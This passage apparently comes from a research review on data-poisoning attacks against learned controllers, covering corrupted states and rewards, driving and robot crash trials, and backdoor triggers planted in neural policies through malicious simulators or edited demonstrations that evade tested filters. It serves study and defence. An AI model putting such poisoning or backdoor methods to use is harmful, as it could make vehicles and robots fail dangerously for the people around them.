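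*Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) proves that the ℓ1 method recovers a linear system exactly, however large the attacks, if the probability of an attack is below one half. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions for exact recovery when the sensors measure only part of the state. However, this line of work, which also includes *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), deals with attackers who disturb the plant itself. The disturbance changes the plant's actual state, and later records start from that changed state.

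Falsified records are harder to handle. In one long recording, each reading belongs to two transitions, so falsifying a quarter of the readings can spoil half of the transitions. A false starting level can also give a record far too much weight. If the attacker changes the starting level of the tank's first record from 1 to 100, that record outweighs the other four, whose weights add up to 8. A guarantee against disturbances therefore doesn't automatically apply to data poisoning.

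*Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) covers falsified data, allowing an attacker to rewrite a small fraction η of separately recorded trajectories in any way. The bound on the error in A then has an extra term proportional to √η, which doesn't shrink as the number of trajectories grows. If the same bound held for B, the result of Mania and colleagues would make the corresponding part of the bound on excess cost proportional to η once the errors were small. The method tolerates only a small share of false trajectories in large systems, because the permitted fraction falls with the square of the number of states.

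None of these methods helps against an attacker who alters every record consistently, as in the eigenvalue shift, because there is no accurate majority to recover.

### Corrupted rewards

The simplest defence against false rewards is for the engineer to choose Q and R and ignore the logged costs. A learner that has to fit the cost can minimise absolute errors here too. In the earlier attack with four records, changing one logged cost taught the tank's learner a gain of −0.2. If the engineer had recorded each pair of level and input twice, a fit with absolute errors would have returned the correct weights despite that change.

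*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) gives near-optimal guarantees for Q-learning when an attacker corrupts some of the rewards. Q-learning is a method that learns the long-run value of each action without a model. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies learners that collect their data online, so that successive records depend on each other. In its setting, each reward has a fixed probability, below one half, of being false.

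*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that learn from a fixed data set, and certifies both an agent's individual actions and its expected total reward. In the paper's experiments, the method guaranteed that performance would fall by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. A bound on lost reward would not by itself show that a controller is stable. Testers could use the LQR to judge how conservative such certificates are, because they can compute the exact loss from each attack and compare the worst loss found with the certified one.

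## How far the results carry over to real controllers

Results about poisoning the LQR could carry over to real machines whose controller is itself an LQR, such as a car with an LQR cruise controller, or to machines with a quite different learner, such as a robot that learns a neural-network policy. An attack that works on the car may fail on the robot, so the two cases need separate evidence.

### Driving trials

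The most direct evidence about LQR controllers in realistic machines comes from driving trials by Burbano and colleagues. They poisoned the data for two methods, the direct data-driven LQR method of Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis and virtual reference feedback tuning of a PID controller. They then tested the learned controllers in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Clean and poisoned controllers faced the same outside disturbances, so the poisoning accounts for the difference between them.

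In the cruise-control trials, the victim's car followed another car at 72, 88 or 104 km/h, with a set gap of 15 or 20 metres. A trial counted as a crash if the gap fell to zero. In the lane-keeping trials, the car drove at a constant speed, and the researchers measured how far it strayed over the lane marking.

| Trial | Clean controllers | Poisoned PID | Poisoned LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, milder disturbances | 0% crashed | 33% crashed | 78% crashed |
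| Cruise control, stronger disturbances | 0% crashed | 100% crashed | 100% crashed |
| Lane keeping, distance over the marking | 0% of car's width | 62% of car's width | 43% of car's width |

The cruise-control percentages are shares of a grid of speeds, gaps and disturbances that the researchers chose, not probabilities of a crash on the road. A grid with a larger share of mild disturbances would probably have given a lower figure than 78%. The lane-keeping percentages measure how far the car crossed the marking as a share of its width. The simulated car was 2.09 metres wide, so the poisoned LQR controller let it stray 0.90 metres over the marking. The 62% in the paper's abstract is the result for the PID controller. The clean result was 0% because the researchers chose the weakest disturbance that brought the clean car to the marking. A stronger disturbance would have pushed that car over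 it.

Ordinary testing could easily miss such a fault. Burbano and colleagues ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles, 30 times on each poisoned cruise controller, for more than 15 hours per controller. It found no crash for the LQR and one for the PID controller. At each step, Acero picks the action that most reduces the time to a collision, and Burbano and colleagues attribute its failure to this lack of planning ahead. For an LQR, an engineer with a trustworthy model can find the fault without a search, by computing how strongly the closed loop amplifies disturbances at each frequency.

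The paper also reports tests of a poisoned controller on two small robotic vehicles, one following the other at 1 m/s. The poisoned controller crashed in 50% of runs under the mildest disturbance and in 100% under the two stronger ones, while the clean controller never crashed. Each setting was run three times. If that means three runs at each of the four following distances, every rate comes from 12 runs. At 95% confidence, six crashes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate from 21% to 79%, and 12 in 12 with a rate as low as 74%. The paper does not state whether the robots' controller was an LQR or a PID controller.

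The robot trials show that a poisoned controller can be dangerous on real hardware. However, the researchers computed the controller from their own model of the robot and installed it themselves, so they did not test whether an independent engineer would have accepted the data and the resulting gain. A real attacker would also need a model of the vehicle and access to the tuning data, for example through a compromised data logger or supplier. The victims in these trials had no anomaly detection or evasive manoeuvres, which Burbano and colleagues say could partly reduce the harm.

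The number of vehicles exposed is also unclear. Burbano and colleagues call PID and LQR standard tools of control engineering and, for LQR, cite the tuning guide of Apollo, an open-source driving system. The guide is good evidence that driving software uses LQR, but not that manufacturers compute the gains automatically from logs that an outsider could alter.

### An apartment and a quadrotor

Evidence from other machines concerns related controllers, not the LQR itself. In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) poisoned the data for a heating controller in a validated nonlinear simulation of an apartment at the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential test building in Stockholm. They used virtual reference feedback tuning to fit a PID controller to recorded airflow commands and temperatures. The simulation sampled the temperature every nine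 minutes.

The data came from two experiments. In the first, random airflow commands almost always stayed between fully closed and fully open. In the second, the commands varied more widely, and the system clipped the roughly 62% that fell outside these limits. With 1,000 clean readings, the second experiment gave more accurate controllers, with a typical temperature error of 0.08 °C over two weeks, compared with 0.12 °C for the first. An engineer who chose between the experiments by their clean results would therefore have picked the one that left the controllers more vulnerable to poisoning.

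Russo and colleagues also found that controllers learned from 100 readings (15 hours of data) resisted the attack better than those learned from 1,000. Linear theory does not obviously predict this. The attack's budget was a percentage of the 2-norm of the recorded inputs, so it grew roughly with the square root of the record's length. In a least-squares fit, the input change needed to move the parameters by a given amount grows at about the same rate, so the two effects should roughly cancel. The nonlinear apartment, the clipping or the attacker's imperfect search could explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The attack also maximised the learner's fitting loss, which predicted instability poorly in the earlier tests on a flexible transmission.

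Yu, Zhao and colleagues studied a predictive controller that, like DeePC, plans from recorded data (*Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, 2022). They call their attack poisoning, but it falsifies the latest sensor readings and leaves the recorded data unaltered, so it is closer to false data injection. The attacker knows every parameter of the controller. If the plant is linear and the sensors measure its whole state, the attack is equivalent to one on ordinary model predictive control.

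The attack was tested on two masses joined by springs, which form a linear system, and on a simulated quadrotor, which is nonlinear. The quadrotor was more sensitive. The designed perturbations increased its tracking error more than ten times as much as random perturbations of the same size.

Linear reasoning predicts a large gap between designed and random perturbations. The quadrotor's controller uses the last six readings of six outputs, or 36 numbers. If an effect depends linearly on 36 numbers, the best perturbation has six times the typical effect of a random one. Repeating the attack each time the controller replans can widen the gap, because random errors partly cancel over time and designed ones need not. The quadrotor's greater sensitivity is harder to interpret. The quadrotor differs from the masses in its reference path, its measurements and the attacker's goal as well as in its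 dynamics, so the comparison is weak evidence that nonlinearity makes a controller easier to attack.

Shinohara and colleagues do consider attacks on the stored file of a predictive controller, but their results come from simulation too.

### The linearisation argument

Most machines are nonlinear, but many are almost linear close to the point where they operate. The next state can then be written as

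x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + r,

where A and B are the slopes of the true dynamics at the operating point, and the remainder r shrinks with the square of the deviation. Halving a small deviation halves the linear part and quarters the remainder, so close enough to the operating point the linear part decides what happens. If every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude less than 1, small deviations die away. If any has magnitude greater than 1, almost all small deviations grow. An attack that teaches a destabilising gain therefore destabilises every smooth plant with the same A and B, at least near the operating point.

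This argument doesn't cover large deviations. Suppose the tank's level also rises by 0.1x² at each step, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 0.1x(t)². With the correct gain of −0.618, the tank recovers from any level less than 6.18 cm too high. With the gain of −0.2 that a controller could learn from false rewards, it recovers only from levels less than 2 cm too high. A level that starts 3 cm too high is 3.3 cm too high after one step and 3.73 cm after two, and keeps rising. The guarantee that false rewards leave an undiscounted LQR stable therefore holds on this tank only for small deviations.

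The learner may also end up with a different gain, because least squares fits the whole range of the data, not just the slope at the operating point. If the clean records of this tank cover levels from 1 to 10 cm, a linear model without a constant term estimates A as about 1.79, although the slope at the set level is 1. Nonlinearity alone therefore shifts the estimate by 0.79, more than some of the attacks on the linear tank did. Anyone testing an attack on a nonlinear plant has to measure this error on clean data first, or they will count part of it as damage from the attack.

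Physical limits can make an attack less harmful than the linear analysis predicts. The eigenvalue shift of Digge and colleagues can produce a learned gain of −2.70 for the linear tank, which makes its running cost infinite. But if the pump can change the level by at most 1 cm per step, the noise-free level swings back and forth by about half a centimetre. On a plant that is unstable without control, limits make an attack more harmful. If the heat source that drifts by 1% per step has weak cooling, no gain can correct a large enough deviation.

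Linearisation fails altogether where the dynamics or the controller switch abruptly, for example when a robot's foot hits the ground. Predictive controllers also switch, because they plan differently once an input reaches its limit. Yu and colleagues compute their attack from a linear approximation of how the plan responds to false readings. This approximation holds only for perturbations too small to change which limits the plan reaches.

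### Hidden states, other costs and unfamiliar learners

Few machines have sensors for every part of their state, so a controller usually has to estimate the rest from past readings, and the gain alone no longer determines the closed loop. Even a slow sensor can change the outcome of an attack. If the tank's sensor reports each level one step late, the controller applies u(t) = Kx(t−1), and the range of stable gains shrinks from between −2 and 0 to between −1 and 0. Shifting the apparent A by 1 leads the learner to a gain of −1.618, which keeps the tank stable without the delay. With the delay, the swings in the level grow by 27% per step. Fotiadis and colleagues also assume full measurement of the state. They note that their deception scheme could use an estimator instead, but that estimation errors might change its effect.

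If the true cost isn't quadratic, the excess quadratic cost can badly understate the harm. Suppose the tank overflows when its level is 5 cm too high, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Changing the gain from −0.618 to −0.2 raises the quadratic cost by 79%, but puts the level above the overflow point about 700 times as often. The crashes in the driving trials are failures of this kind. Without a quadratic cost, the best policy is generally nonlinear and the Riccati equation no longer gives the lowest cost, so a tester can only estimate the damage. The reward attack of Ma and colleagues also loses its convex form. The attacker may be able to teach policies that no LQR learner would adopt, although Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that bounded false rewards have limits in other problems as well.

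An attacker who is wrong about the learner usually misses the target. On the tank, an attack that guessed the discounting wrong missed only narrowly, because just one number was wrong. Against a neural network, the attacker may also have to guess the architecture, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Attacks that act through the apparent plant, such as the deception of Fotiadis and colleagues, should be less sensitive to these details, although the defender in that work still has to know the adversary's objective.

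An LQR learner with positive definite cost weights has a single optimal gain for each fitted model, whereas a neural network has many good settings of its weights, and training ends at one that depends partly on chance. The attacker's calculations are also less reliable for a neural network. Russo and Proutiere replace the victim's optimisation with the condition that its gradient is zero, which identifies the optimum if the problem is convex and smooth enough. In a neural network, the gradient can also be zero at a saddle point or a poor local optimum. Their formula for how the learned parameters respond to the data needs the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, which doesn't exist where the optimum is flat in some direction.

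Linear control problems, too, can have more than one optimal gain, which is why Anand's attacker could not guarantee that the learner would choose the destabilising one. When there are several optima, a tester should compare the controllers' behaviour instead of their parameters and report how often the attack works over many training runs.

### Deep reinforcement learning and robot learning

An attack on a world model is a close neural counterpart of poisoning the LQR's recorded states. A world model is a network that predicts the next state, and an agent plans by trying out action sequences in it. Like a certainty-equivalent learner, the agent treats the model as correct. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers a developer who trains such a model and later fine-tunes it on records from a robot or a simulator. The attacker alters a limited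 share of the recorded next states and leaves the current states, actions and rewards unchanged.

The attack has the same two stages as that of King, Do and Chen on the LQR. The attacker first looks for a false model and then alters the data so that training moves towards it. The false model P′ should minimise

(true return of the policy planned in P′) + λ × (prediction error of P′),

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying close to the real dynamics. For the LQR, the learner's response to a false model follows from the Riccati equation. Here the attacker has to approximate it by repeatedly training a policy in the false model, and also needs an estimate of how the return changes with the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for that estimate. In their main experiments the attacker knows the victim's network and its weights, and they also test one who lacks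 the exact weights and the downstream task.

Altering a small share of the training records caused large drops in the performance of two world models, TD-MPC2 and DINO-WM, on several suites of simulated continuous-control tasks. The altered data also got past the defences tested, which included filters for large prediction errors, a test that adds up small deviations over time, and training that discards the records that fit worst. None of these defences had been adapted to the attack.

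The failure of the filters agrees with the LQR results, in which data that perfectly fit a false linear model pass any residual test. The size of the damage agrees less well. For the LQR, a small model error degrades performance only slightly unless the plant is close to instability, but Hu and colleagues found large losses even though they kept the false models close to the clean ones.

One likely explanation is that a network can be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places, while an error of 0.1 in the tank's A produces a prediction error of 0.1x at every level x. A planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to find the places where the network overestimates the outcome, and the errors compound over a long plan. If this is right, the LQR's tolerance of small model errors is a poor guide to agents that plan with neural networks.

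An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger by corrupting the dynamics. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who supplies the simulator in which a victim trains a robot. The victim computes the rewards separately, so the attacker can neither read nor change them. When the trigger appears in training and the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator ignores the agent's commands for a while and executes random actions instead. Random actions earn poor rewards in almost any useful task, so the agent learns to take the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger appears. Without the trigger, it behaves normally.

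Rathbun and colleagues tested this attack on simulated robots with continuous actions and on Atari games. They report that it did at least as well as earlier backdoor attacks that require more access, including control of the rewards. The backdoor also carried over to a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at an intersection when the trigger appeared.

False states also do more harm than false rewards in the LQR, since they can destabilise an undiscounted learner and false rewards normally can't. But false states harm the LQR learner by giving it the wrong model, whereas the malicious simulator changes which actions earn the most reward. Because the reasons differ, the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence that one result explains the other.

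An LQR test of the malicious simulator would not have revealed the danger. Suppose that in a tenth of the tank's records the pump moved at random instead of following its command. With enough data, least squares would estimate B as 0.9 instead of 1. The learned gain would be −0.647, and the running cost would rise by only 0.15%. The linear learner averages the random records into two numbers, but a network can learn a separate response to the trigger. Burbano and colleagues hid a fault in an LQR controller, but that fault depends on how a disturbance varies over time, not on one special state.

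Robots can also learn by copying demonstrations, which is called behavioural cloning. It uses no rewards, so reward poisoning can't affect it. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025) reports that small, simple edits to the demonstrations were enough to plant an effective trigger.

A linear learner that copies demonstrations of u = −0.618x is much harder to subvert. If it fits the gain by least squares, the attacker has to move the gain to 0 or beyond −2 to stop the tank from returning to its level. Moving it to 0 takes the smaller change to the data, but that change is still as large, in the 2-norm, as all the recorded inputs together. This calculation covers only general instability, whereas Kalra et al. wanted a fault that appears when a trigger is present. The two results don't contradict each other, but a tester who ran only the linear version would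 be far too confident in cloning.

### What would count as evidence of transfer

A tester could run the same attacks on an LQR problem and a neural-network problem and check whether they rank in the same order of harm. The attacks need the same relative budget and access to the same fields in both cases, and each needs a random-corruption baseline. Three attacks can be ranked in six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. With five attacks, the chance is one in 120. Defences can be compared in the same way if each faces an attacker who knows about it. The comparison can include only defences that run on both problems, which rules out those that rely on a linear model of the plant.

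The driving trials allow a small comparison of this kind. Linear analysis gives each poisoned controller a peak amplification. For cruise control, the peak is higher for the LQR (14.31 dB) than for the PID controller (3.3 dB), and the LQR crashed more often under milder disturbances. For lane keeping, it is higher for the PID controller (7.96 dB against 5.44 dB), and the PID controller strayed further. The controller with the higher peak was therefore the more dangerous one in both tasks, even though the order of the two controllers reversed. This agreement would happen by chance one time in four, so it is only suggestive.

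The lane-keeping result also gives a rough check on the size of the effect. The clean car deviated by 0.755 metres from the centre of its lane, and the poisoned cars by 1.65 metres (LQR) and 2.05 metres (PID), or 2.2 and 2.7 times as far. The linear peaks correspond to factors of 1.87 and 2.5, which are fairly close for a nonlinear simulator. This agreement also makes it less likely that the paper swapped the two lane-keeping peaks, a possibility left open by its conflicting tables.

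A prediction made in advance would be more convincing than a match found afterwards. A tester could linearise a simulated vehicle, calculate the attack budget at which the learned controller should become unstable, and then run the full simulation with budgets above and below it. If failures begin near the predicted budget on several different vehicles, the linear analysis is useful for that class of machine. If they begin at much smaller budgets, the analysis makes the controller look safer than it is.

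To find out why a result fails to carry over, the tester should change one thing at a time. Training a neural-network policy on the tank changes only the learner, and the true lowest cost is still known exactly. The tester can then change only the plant by training an LQR controller on a simulated robot. Comparing these two cases with the ordinary ones, LQR on the tank and a neural network on the robot, separates the effect of the network from the effect of nonlinear dynamics. Yu and colleagues carried out half of this design by running the same kind of controller on a linear and a nonlinear plant.

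The evidence still lacks a trial of the whole process on real machines. One team would poison some of the data files within a stated budget. A second team would tune controllers from clean and poisoned files without knowing which were which, and would use its usual checks to reject any file or gain that looked wrong. The accepted controllers would then run on the same hardware, enough times to distinguish a crash rate of 50% from one of 20%.
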